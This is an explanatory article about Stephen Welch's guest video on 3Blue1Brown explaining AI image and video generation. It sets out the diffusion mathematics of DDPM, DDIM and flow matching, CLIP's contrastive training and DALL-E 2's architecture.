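# The Welch Labs guest video on 3Blue1Brown about how AI images and videos are made

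## What is the video, and how did it come to be on 3Blue1Brown?

*But how do AI images and videos actually work?* is a video of 37 minutes and 20 seconds that the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown published on 25 July 2025. It explains diffusion models, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into a picture or video clip over many small steps, and the methods for steering those steps with a written prompt. Stephen Welch, who runs the channel Welch Labs, wrote and narrated it as a guest. It is the ninth video in 3Blue1Brown's playlist on neural networks and the first there by anyone other than the channel's owner.

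### The channel and its neural network series

Grant Sanderson, who owns 3Blue1Brown, earned a mathematics degree at Stanford in 2015 and uploaded his first video that March. He made lessons for Khan Academy, a free online school, for a year before working on the channel full time. Most of its videos use animation to explain university mathematics. Sanderson makes the animations with manim, an open-source Python library he wrote that turns code describing a curve, grid or formula into video.

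Sanderson made the neural network playlist in two bursts, seven years apart. According to the dates on 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* page, he published lessons in 2017 on what a network is (5 October), how it learns (16 October) and the calculus behind the learning (3 November). In 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, he added chapters on transformers (1 April), attention (7 April) and how a language model might store facts (31 August). On 20 November 2024 he told his mailing list about one more, *Large Language Models explained briefly*, a light overview for people who did not want the full course.

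Welch's video followed eight months later. Wang's *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*, a viewer's study notes, places it ninth in the series, which matches a count of the earlier videos. The 2024 titles begin at "chapter 5", which implies four videos from 2017, and three numbered chapters and the brief overview bring the total to eight. 3Blue1Brown's own website lags behind YouTube, and in April 2026 its series page still ended with the 2024 lessons, without the guest video.

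### Three ideas the video takes for granted

Welch assumes viewers know much of what Sanderson taught in those chapters. Early on, he says that the network inside a video generator is a transformer, the same type of model that runs ChatGPT, without explaining what a transformer is. A newcomer needs to understand transformers and two simpler ideas behind them.

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. In 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the opening lesson, Sanderson builds one that reads handwritten digits. The input is a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, hence 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The output is ten numbers, one for each digit, and the largest of them is the network's answer. In between sit two layers of 16 "neurons", each of which is simply a place that holds a number. To fill a neuron, the computer multiplies every number in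 the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function σ. For a whole layer at once this reads

$$a^{(1)} = \sigma\left(W a^{(0)} + b\right),$$

where $a^{(0)}$ lists the numbers in the old layer, $a^{(1)}$ those in the new one, $W$ is the table of weights and $b$ the list of biases. The digit reader has 784·16 + 16·16 + 16·10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, 13,002 parameters in all. Nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from random values, runs labelled examples through the network, and computes an error $C$ that grows as the outputs stray from the right labels. Then it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

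$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla C(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is all 13,002 numbers together, $\nabla C$ is the slope of the error with respect to each of them, and $\eta$ is a small step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the efficient way to compute the slopes. Diffusion models learn the same way, with different examples and a different error.

The next idea is that vectors can carry meaning. A vector is a list of numbers, and a list of *n* numbers also marks a point in *n*-dimensional space, or a direction from the origin. The 784 pixel values of a digit already form a vector. Words have no pixel values, so a language model gives each word, or piece of a word, its own vector, called an embedding. Training adjusts the numbers in these embeddings along with all the other weights, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that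 point in similar directions. Differences between vectors can also carry meaning. In the standard example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", though such sums are only approximate. Sanderson covers word embeddings in the first chapter of April 2024. Welch treats an image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, and he opens his explanation with nearly five minutes on CLIP, a pair of networks that maps pictures and captions to vectors in a shared space.

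A transformer takes in a whole sequence of vectors and refines them together. Willison (2024), in *11th April 2024*, a blog note on Sanderson's attention chapter, described it as "the algorithm behind most LLMs", that is, large language models. Its central operation is attention. From each vector $x_i$ in the sequence the model computes three more, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying it with three trained tables of weights. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add) scores how much item *j* matters to item *i*. The model rescales these scores into positive weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and then updates

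$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j w_{ij} v_j.$$

In "the river bank", the vector for "bank" takes in information from "river" and moves away from the financial sense. After each round of attention, every vector passes separately through a small plain network of the 2017 kind. Sanderson looks for stored facts in these networks in his chapter on the subject. The model repeats both steps many times. A language model then uses the last vector to give every possible next word a probability, picks one, appends it, and starts again.

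Transformers can work with more than words. Welch's running example is Wan 2.1, an openly available video generator. While a language model uses a transformer to produce the next word, Wan 2.1 passes a video of pure noise through one and gets back another video that is still mostly noise but has a hint of structure.

### A commission for a paternity leave

Sanderson appears in the last two minutes to explain why someone else presented the video. He and his wife had just had their first baby. To keep the channel going during his leave, he asked several creators whose work he liked to make videos for it, and paid them from viewers' contributions through the subscription service Patreon. He kept "some editorial oversight" over the videos, and paying supporters could watch and comment on them before publication. Welch credits Sanderson with "very helpful feedback".

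The length of that exchange can only be inferred. In an Ohio State University article about him, Vilas Winstein, a graduate of the university and another of the guests, says that Sanderson's email arrived in January. If Welch heard at around the same time, he had about six months.

Welch's video was the first of five guest videos. Sanderson announced the other four to his mailing list: *The AI that solved IMO Geometry Problems* by the channel Aleph0 (17 August), Winstein's *Simulating Phase Change* (28 August), *Exploration & Epiphany*, about the artist Sol LeWitt's incomplete open cubes and the group theory behind them (7 September), and *Why Ruler and Compass?* (18 September). The planned order evidently changed, because Sanderson says at the end of Welch's video that the piece on modern art and group theory will come next, but it came fourth. He announced his own next lesson on 5 October.

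The video's title also changed. Sanderson called it *But how do AI videos actually work?* in his announcement of 25 July, as did Sharda (2025) in a blog post the next day, *How Diffusion Models Power AI Videos*. By 19 August, when Gagan (2025) recommended it in *Stable Diffusion explanation*, on the forum of the fast.ai programming course, the title covered images as well. The later title fits better because, although Welch opens with moving pictures, much of his evidence consists of still images, especially a tree in a desert that he repeatedly generates with the image model Stable Diffusion 2. His published code is in a folder named "sora", which is also the name of OpenAI's video generator, and this suggests that he started with video.

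In the video's description, Welch credits himself as writer, and himself, Sam Baskin and Pranav Gundu as producers. He made many of the animations with manim and smalldiffusion, researcher Chenyang Yuan's compact code library for training diffusion models, so the arrows and moving dots on screen mostly show what real but tiny networks computed. For example, Welch says in a technical note that two pictures of what should be the same field of arrows, at 17:15 and 30:30, differ slightly because he trained different models for different parts of the video, and each probably started from different random values.

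Welch thanks three researchers. Jonathan Ho co-wrote two papers central to the video, the 2020 paper that made diffusion work well for images and a later one on strengthening the effect of a prompt. Preetum Nakkiran co-wrote an introductory tutorial that Welch recommends for the theory. Yuan, besides the library, has a tutorial and an MIT course on the subject. He also offered a different explanation from the narration's for why one of Welch's experiments gives a blurry picture, which appears in the notes under the video.

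### Stephen Welch

Welch has a background in engineering and holds degrees from Georgia Tech and Berkeley. When he appeared on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Big Global Problems Worth Solving with Machine Learning* (2021), he was leading a team at Mariner, which uses neural networks to spot manufacturing defects. Before that he had run machine learning at a self-driving start-up. He also taught computer vision to graduate students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. He ran Welch Labs on the side, and told the podcast he had stumbled into it in 2013, when he was watching the channel MinutePhysics and wondered why nobody made similar videos about machine learning.

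In *-e^iπ to Watch*, a June 2025 interview with the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, he gave the date as 2014 and said he was frustrated with the explanations of neural networks then available. The two accounts are consistent if the idea came in one year and the video in the next. At the time of the interview, he had been working on the channel full time since 2024, with a couple of freelancers.

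His aims in teaching go back to college, where he lost his childhood love of mathematics after meeting only a "dry technical husk" of the subject, a phrase he borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. He tries to avoid this in his own teaching by using history and story. He spends much of his time on research, builds each video around one question, and mixes overhead shots of hand drawing with manim animation. A typical Welch Labs video runs about 20 minutes, so the piece for Sanderson is nearly twice his usual length. He had already covered AI in recent Welch Labs videos, including *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer* and others on the perceptron, an early ancestor of today's neural networks, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model.

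He also told The Aperiodical that a book on AI should be out in December 2025, and it seems to have arrived on time. Wang's notes cite *The Welch Labs Illustrated Guide to AI*, dated 2025, and its ninth chapter, on video and image generation, which is subtitled "AI videos are Brownian motion backwards". Brownian motion is the random jitter of small particles in a fluid. The guest video opens with the same comparison, so the book's explanation of diffusion is apparently similar.

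### What a second author brought to the series

Earlier chapters in the playlist used pictures only as input to a network. The 2017 digit reader takes in pixels and returns a label, and the 2024 language models take in text and return text. Welch's video covers models that take in text and return pixels. Wang's *DL8 · Image & Video Generation*, a map of the whole series, sorts the chapters into structure, learning, architecture and generation, and puts only Welch's under generation. This is slightly unfair to the chapters on language models, which also generate things.

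Diffusion models generate differently from language models, though, and this is the larger addition. A language model trains on predicting the next word, and it writes from left to right without revising. A diffusion model trains on pictures with added noise and learns to estimate that noise. When it generates, it revises the whole frame repeatedly, 50 times in Welch's demonstration with Wan 2.1.

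Welch also teaches differently from Sanderson. Sanderson likes to build ideas from scratch. In the first lesson he asks what adjustable numbers a neuron would need to detect an edge, and he reaches the formula by answering that question. Later he gives the calculus of backpropagation its own chapter. Welch starts from a finished system and removes parts of it. He shortens a prompt about an astronaut until nothing is left and finds that Wan 2.1 still produces a video, of a woman. He deletes the line of code that adds noise during generation and shows how much worse the results are. He gives the dates of the papers, shows their algorithms on screen and says which parts surprised him when he first read them. Twice he refers the viewer to a tutorial instead of working through a long derivation. The video brings the viewer much closer to the research than the earlier chapters do, but it doesn't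 teach enough for a patient student to rebuild an image generator, whereas Sanderson's lessons are nearly enough to rebuild the digit reader.

### Running order

The section titles and starting times are from Welch. The longest part by far, at just over ten minutes, covers the geometric picture of what a diffusion model learns.

| Start | Section | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Intro | Wan 2.1 turns noise into an astronaut; plan of the video |
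| 3:37 | CLIP | How two networks learn to match pictures with captions |
| 6:25 | Shared Embedding Space | Arithmetic with the vectors of pictures and words |
| 8:16 | Diffusion Models & DDPM | The 2020 Berkeley method and two puzzles about it |
| 11:44 | Learning Vector Fields | The same method on images of only two pixels |
| 22:00 | DDIM | Generation in fewer steps, without fresh noise |
| 25:25 | Dall E 2 | OpenAI joins CLIP to a diffusion model |
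| 26:37 | Conditioning | The prompt as an extra input to the network |
| 30:02 | Guidance | Amplifying the effect of the prompt |
| 33:39 | Negative Prompts | Steering away from a list of unwanted features |
| 34:27 | Outro | Welch's closing thoughts |
| 35:32 | About guest videos | Sanderson on his leave and the commissions |

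## How does the video explain that noise becomes a picture?

Welch first describes how he once assumed image generation worked. The method adds a little noise to each training picture, step by step, until nothing of the picture is left. It then trains a network to undo a single step, such as predicting the picture after step 1 from the noisier one after step 2. To generate a picture, the network starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes its own output as input. Welch says this approach "really does not work well", and virtually no modern model uses it.

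Welch contrasts this with the two algorithms of DDPM (Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models), a method a Berkeley team published in 2020. He was surprised that the network predicts all the noise in a picture at once, which looks much harder than predicting only the last bit. He was also surprised that the computer adds fresh random noise after each step of generation, even though the aim is to remove noise.

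### The Berkeley method in three formulas

The video shows these algorithms on screen but mostly leaves the notation alone. In the set-up of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, there are 1000 noising steps. Step $t$ dims the picture slightly and adds Gaussian noise, meaning a random number from a bell curve for every pixel, with a variance $\beta_t$ that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Sums of Gaussian noise are Gaussian again, so nobody has to run the steps in order. One formula jumps straight to step $t$:

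$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is noise of variance 1, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. This product falls from almost 1 to about 0.00004. By then the clean picture is multiplied by about 0.006, so the result is practically all noise.

For training, the computer picks a picture, a step $t$ and some noise $\varepsilon$, mixes them, and adjusts the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to reduce

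$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2.$$

Generation starts from pure noise $x_{1000}$ and repeats

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise, left out only in the last step, and $\sigma_t^2$ can simply equal $\beta_t$. So the network estimates the whole of the noise every time, but each step subtracts only a small share of the estimate.

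### Why predict all the noise?

Welch explains the training target using pictures with only two pixels. Each picture is a point on a plane, with one pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. He arranges his dataset along a spiral, an arbitrary shape that gives the network some structure to learn. Most of the plane lies off the spiral, just as most arrangements of pixels don't form a recognizable picture. Adding noise to a picture moves its point in a random direction, and doing this a hundred times produces a random walk, the same process as Brownian motion. The network has to reverse these walks.

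Suppose it sees the end of a 100-step walk and has to predict the last step. That step went in a random direction, so a single example carries very little information. Over many walks there is a signal, because points on the whole drift away from the spiral, and the network can learn to point back. Welch says one can prove that this leads to the same answer as predicting the total noise divided by the number of steps. He skips the proof, but it is short. Write the walk as $x_n = x_0 + \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_n$, with independent steps of equal size. If you know only where a walk began and ended, you have no reason to credit one step with more of the distance than another, so the expected value of every step is $(x_n - x_0)/n$. Averaging over the possible starting points gives

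$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_n \mid x_n] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_n - x_0 \mid x_n]}{n}.$$

Training on squared error pushes a network towards the expected value of its target. The last step and the total divided by 100 have the same expected value, so the ideal network is the same for both, but individual examples of the last step vary more. If each step has variance 1, the total divided by 100 has variance 100/100² = 0.01. The other 0.99 is pure chance, which a network trained on single steps has to average away over a great many examples. *Step-by-Step Diffusion* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2024), the tutorial that Welch recommends, also discusses predicting the clean picture under the heading "variance reduction".

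DDPM's steps are unequal and also dim the picture, so the last step's share of the noise isn't exactly $1/n$. The same reasoning gives an expected share of $(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times $\varepsilon$, which is the factor in the generation formula above. A DDPM network therefore undoes one step at a time when it generates, although its training target spans the whole walk.

Welch's verdict on the naive approach is a little too strong, though. Ho and colleagues also tried a one-step target, but theirs was the average of the previous picture given both the noisy and the clean one, which removed much of the randomness. They tested both targets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. With the weighting of noise levels prescribed by their theory, the one-step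 target scored 13.22 and noise prediction 13.51, which is nearly the same. When they dropped the weighting and used the plain loss $L$, noise prediction improved to 3.17, while the one-step target became unstable and gave poor pictures. Much of the gain came from the plain loss, which puts less weight on nearly clean pictures so that training focuses on harder cases.

### Arrows towards likelier pictures

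After training, the network assigns an arrow to each point of the plane, which makes it a vector field. Welch calls this the score function and says that it points towards "more likely, less noisy data". In formulas, the score is the gradient of the log probability density $p_t$ of the noisy pictures, and

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t = x]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

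The score is thus the predicted noise with its sign flipped and its length rescaled. This is useful because nobody can write down the probability density of photographs, but a network trained only to predict noise can be used to compute the slope of that density.

Welch starts his history of diffusion in 2020, but most of the method's parts are older. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used ideas from thermodynamics to introduce the approach of destroying data with noise and learning to reverse the process. Brian Anderson had shown in 1982 that a diffusion run backwards is also a diffusion, with the score in its equation. Aapo Hyvärinen worked out how to fit a score to data in 2005, and Pascal Vincent connected that to removing noise in 2011. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained one network on many noise levels and generated pictures with it. Their method scored 25.32 on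 CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Ho and colleagues, against 3.17 for DDPM (lower is better), which supports Welch's claim that the Berkeley paper put diffusion on the map.

### The time input and the sudden turn

The right arrow at a given point depends on how much noise there is. After 100 steps the points are widely scattered, and the network can only point roughly toward the spiral. After one step they are still close to it, and the arrows can follow its curves. A network that receives only the coordinates would have to blend the arrows for all noise levels, so it also receives $t$, which in the video runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (the hundredth step). Something similar holds for real pictures. In a talk on the AI Engineer conference's site (2026), Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind adds noise to a picture of a rabbit. The whiskers disappear first, and the silhouette stays visible much longer.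 Generation runs the other way, and Ho and colleagues saw large features appear first and details last.

The learned field changes unevenly as Welch plays it from $t=1$ down to 0. The arrows point at the centre of the spiral until about $t=0.4$, then turn toward the spiral itself. Welch says "It feels like a phase change" but doesn't elaborate.

An even smaller dataset shows where the swing comes from. Let a picture be one pixel, either black (−1) or white (+1), equally often. Given a noisy value $x$, the odds of white against black are $\exp\big(2\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x/(1-\bar\alpha)\big)$ to 1, and so the best guess of the clean pixel, the average of the two possibilities weighted by these odds, is

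$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x}{1-\bar\alpha}\right).$$

When $x = 0.5$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.1$, which is heavy noise, the guess is about 0.17. White is somewhat more likely than black (59 per cent), and the average of the two is a grey that occurs nowhere in the dataset. With $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, the same $x$ gives a guess of almost exactly 1, because at this lower noise level a value of 0.5 is overwhelming evidence for white. Similarly, the arrows on the spiral first point at the average of the whole spiral and then, as the noise falls, at the part of the curve that the point probably came from.

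This example also shows when the turn happens. When $\bar\alpha$ is below ½, the noisy pixel values form a single hump around zero, and the score points towards the middle. Above ½ they form two humps, and the score near the middle points away from it. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, solved the same dataset for the full generation process, which also pushes the pixel's value away from zero a little at each step. There the middle becomes unstable slightly earlier, at $\bar\alpha = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$. (The resemblance to Welch's 0.4 is a coincidence, since his $t$ counts noising steps and $\bar\alpha$ measures how much of the picture survives.) Before this point random nudges hardly matter because the pixel drifts back to the middle, but near it a small nudge decides whether the pixel becomes black or white.

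They also tested trained image models by skipping the early part of generation and starting late from ordinary random noise. In all the datasets, quality held up to a certain starting time and then dropped sharply. Much of the early work in a standard run seems to have little effect on the result. They also measured how the pull between two particular generated pictures splits in two, and the split came considerably later. Real image data therefore probably go through several such transitions, from coarse choices to fine ones.

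Welch's phrase "phase change" is close to literally true for pictures with many thousands of pixels, though in his two-dimensional example the turn is a quick but smooth crossover. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) call the transition "speciation" in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, and studied it for two clusters of data in many dimensions. They ran generation down to some noise level, made two copies of the half-finished result, let each continue with its own random noise, and computed how often both ended in the same cluster. They found a probability of one half when the copies are made early and 1 when they are made late. As the number of dimensions grows, the change between these values becomes steeper, and in the limit it is a jump, which is what physicists mean by a phase transition. The transition happens when $\bar\alpha$ times the variance of the data along their main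 direction of spread equals 1, and experiments on four real image collections agreed with the theory.

This has become a small research field. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) works out how changing the noising process shifts the moment when an image commits to a category, such as cats or dogs. *Score Shocks* (2026) shows that when the process adds noise without dimming the image, the score obeys Burgers' equation, which physicists use to describe shock waves.

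### The blurry tree

Welch shows why the fresh noise matters by removing it. With DDPM sampling, Stable Diffusion 2 turns a prompt for a tree in the desert into a nice picture, but when he deletes the line of code that adds noise, the result is "a tiny sad blurry tree". In the spiral example, he follows 256 points for 64 steps. The points jump about chaotically with the noise and mostly land on the curve, but without it they all move quickly to the centre and then slowly to a single inner edge.

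He explains the need for added noise in terms of averages. If the steps are small, the possible previous pictures $x_{t-1}$ for a given $x_t$ follow a bell curve. The network has learned only the mean of that curve, so drawing a sample requires adding noise to the mean. Without the noise, every point moves toward the average of the data, and an average of many desert trees is a blur. He admits that the analogy "breaks down a bit here", because the points in the spiral example do end up on the spiral and so should correspond to sharp pictures with too little variety. He suggests that in high dimensions the process somehow doesn't reach the realistic pictures.

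In the notes under the video, Welch relays a different explanation, offered by Chenyang Yuan, whose code library he used. At each step, the network receives the current picture and a value $t$ that implies a certain amount of noise. Without fresh noise, the picture contains less noise than $t$ implies, so the network removes too much, which drives the picture towards the mean of the dataset.

Suppose a step should lower the noise, measured relative to the strength of the picture, from 10 to 9.8. The DDPM formula without its last term lowers it to 9.6, and the fresh noise brings it back up to 9.8. Without that fresh noise, the next call to the network is given the wrong noise level, and the error compounds. If the clean pixel followed a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula without fresh noise would multiply $x$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ at each step. After 1000 steps, every starting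 value would have shrunk to about 0.6 per cent of itself, so even with a perfect network every picture would end up close to the average picture.

The evidence favours Yuan's explanation. If missing randomness caused the blur, every generator that adds no fresh noise would produce blurry pictures, and they don't. NVIDIA has published a sampler, a few lines long, that keeps 98 per cent of the noisy picture at each step, mixes in 2 per cent of the network's clean guess, and lowers the stated noise level by the same 2 per cent. It adds no noise and is a valid method, even though the clean guess is a blurry average of all the pictures that might be under the noise. So Welch is right that the network predicts averages and about why DDPM adds noise, but neither point explains the blur. Yuan only says "probably", and his note doesn't settle why the tree stays blurry when the spiral points at least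 reach the curve. Welch comes close to the same view a few minutes later, when he gets good trees without fresh noise and attributes them to smaller steps.

### Generation without fresh noise

Those good trees come from DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. They noticed that the DDPM loss depends only on how noisy the picture is at each $t$, and not on the path by which it became so. A network trained for DDPM therefore serves equally well for other paths, including one without chance. In each step the computer first works out the clean picture implied by the predicted noise, and then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next lower level:

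$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\varepsilon_\theta.$$

The formula now ensures the right noise level. In the example above, the level goes from 10 to 9.8. Because the formula works for any lower level, the computer can skip most of the 1000 steps.

That mattered a great deal at the time. On a consumer graphics card of 2020, DDPM needed about 20 hours for 50,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. These were the FID scores on CIFAR-10, from one trained network:

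| Steps | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 367.43 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 32.72 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 9.99 |
| 1000 | 4.04 | 3.17 |

The DDPM column uses the noise setting from the original Berkeley code for this dataset, which works poorly for short runs. With less fresh noise, DDPM scored 8.01 at 50 steps, still clearly worse than DDIM. At the full 1000 steps, DDPM was slightly better than DDIM.

Welch justifies the switch with differential equations, and credits a second paper, by Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. (Its first author is Yang Song, the DDIM author is Jiaming Song.) With infinitely many tiny steps, noising becomes the stochastic equation $dx = f\,dt + g\,dw$, where $f$ is the steady drift (for DDPM, the dimming), $dw$ a random nudge and $g$ its strength. Its reversal, with time running from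 $T$ down to 0, is

$$dx = \left[f - g^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt + g\,d\bar w.$$

One can now stop following single points and ask how the density of the whole cloud changes. The Fokker–Planck equation gives the answer:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(f p_t) + \tfrac12 g^2\,\nabla^2 p_t.$$

The last term describes spreading by random motion. Because $\nabla p_t = p_t\nabla\log p_t$, one can rewrite it as a flow and merge it with the first:

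$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\Big(\big[f - \tfrac12 g^2\,\nabla\log p_t\big]\,p_t\Big).$$

This equation describes a cloud whose points all move with the velocity in square brackets, without randomness. The ordinary differential equation $dx/dt = f - \tfrac12 g^2\nabla\log p_t$ therefore moves the cloud through the same densities as the random process, although, as Welch notes, individual points end up in different places. The factor ½ also supports Yuan's diagnosis, because deleting only the random term from the reverse equation leaves the full score term, which is twice what motion without noise requires.

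The random and deterministic equations produce "the same distribution" only with a perfect score function and infinitely small steps. With a trained network, they define two different models, and the results in the table differ even at 1000 steps. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats the two models separately. DDIM also differs slightly from the ordinary differential equation in the second paper. Jiaming Song and colleagues prove that the two agree in the limit of infinitely small steps, but the two methods divide the path into steps differently, which changes the result when there are few steps.

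### Flow matching

Wan 2.1, the video generator from Welch's opening, uses what he calls "a generalization of DDIM called flow matching". He gives it one sentence. In flow matching, the designer first chooses paths that lead from noise to data and then trains a network to predict the velocity along them. The simplest choice is a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$, on which the velocity is $\varepsilon - x_0$ throughout. The loss is

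$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\varepsilon - x_0)\big\|^2,$$

and generation starts at $t=1$ with pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until $t=0$. Many lines cross at any given point, so the network again learns an average, and the paths it actually produces are curved.

Nakkiran and colleagues write that flow matching "can be thought of as a generalization of DDIM". This is a fair description of generation, because both methods move points along a deterministic velocity field, and with a suitable choice of paths flow matching reproduces DDIM. It describes training less well. DDIM uses a network already trained to predict noise, whereas flow matching sets a new training target and doesn't require the starting distribution to be Gaussian. For the straight lines above, the difference is small because $x_t$ and the predicted noise determine the velocity.

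## How does the video explain that words steer the picture?

A plain diffusion model produces a plausible picture, but the user can't choose what it shows. To follow a prompt, the model needs the text as numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, can provide them. Welch introduces CLIP at the start of the video and returns to it after explaining diffusion. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector of 512 numbers. Training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions.

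### How CLIP learns which caption fits

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet as training data. They first trained a network to write out each caption, but it learned slowly because people describe the same picture in many different ways. Training went much faster when the networks only had to match each picture in a batch to its caption.

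The batch in the video contains photos of a cat, a dog and Welch himself, with a caption for each. The encoders produce three image vectors $u_i$ and three text vectors $v_j$, and the computer rescales them all to length 1. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Suppose that early in training the nine similarities are these:

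| | "a photo of a cat" | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dog photo | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photo of Welch | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The computer multiplies them by a scale $s$ and turns each row into probabilities:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}{\sum_k e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_k}}.$$

Training starts with $s = 1/0.07 \approx 14.3$. For the dog photo, the three exponentials are then 35.6, 72.6 and 4.2, so the right caption gets a probability of 0.646, and the loss for this row is −ln 0.646 = 0.44. The three rows average 0.33. The same calculation down the columns, which finds the right photo for each caption, gives 0.32. The overall loss is the mean of these two averages, about 0.33. Blind guessing would give ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

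Gradient descent then raises the dog photo's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other two. The reduction is largest for the cat caption, which had a probability of 0.32, and very small for the caption about a man, which had 0.04. In the real training, a batch held 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

This loss depends only on the differences between similarities in the same row or column. Adding the same amount to all nine similarities would not change the loss, so it doesn't force matching pairs towards a similarity of 1. Training also adjusts the scale $s$, up to a cap of 100. At 100, the dog photo's caption in the table above would have a probability of 0.993, although the similarity between the photo and its caption is only 0.30.

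### Hat minus no hat

Welch takes two photos of himself, one with a hat and one without, and subtracts the hatless photo's CLIP vector from the other photo's. He compares the difference with the text vectors of a few hundred common words. "Hat" is the closest match, with a similarity of 0.165, followed by "cap" and "helmet". He concludes that CLIP's geometry allows arithmetic on "the pure ideas or concepts" in pictures and text.

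CLIP gives low similarity scores even to correct matches, which is why the score here is only 0.165 on a scale that ends at 1. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that its image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate narrow cones. They traced this gap to the encoders' random starting values, which separate the two groups before training, and to contrastive training, which keeps them apart. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that matching pairs score far below 1 but still higher than mismatched ones, which is enough for ranking. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including too little training and captions that omit much of the picture, and notes that narrowing the gap afterwards can make the model perform worse.

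The gap lowers the hat score because subtracting one photo vector from another cancels whatever all image vectors have in common, while the vector for "hat" still contains what all text vectors have in common. If that shared part had length 0.8 and were at right angles to the rest, the part specific to hats would have length 0.6, and even a perfect match in meaning would score only 0.6. The two photos probably also differ in pose and lighting, which lowers the score further.

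A score of 0.165 is only moderately impressive on its own. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.044 of zero, but the best of 300 random candidates would reach about 0.13. The runners-up are better evidence, because three kinds of headgear would be unlikely to rank at the top by chance. The experiment shows that the difference vector contains something about headgear, but one pair of photos can't show that CLIP's space consists of "pure ideas".

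### DALL-E 2 and the step the video passes over

CLIP turns pictures into vectors but not vectors into pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 of 2022 does the latter with a diffusion model. As Welch presents it, the text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and this vector steers a diffusion model that has learned to invert the image encoder. The actual system, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, call unCLIP, has another step in between. A network named the prior first generates an image vector $z_i$ from the caption $y$, and a decoder then generates the picture $x$ from that vector:

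$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z_i, y)\,P(z_i \mid y).$$

The better of the two priors they tried is a diffusion model that removes noise from a vector instead of a picture. This transformer takes the caption, CLIP's text vector, the noise level and a noisy image vector, and predicts the clean image vector. The system generates two candidate vectors and keeps the one that more closely matches the text vector. The decoder then makes a 64 × 64 pixel picture, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 1024 × 1024.

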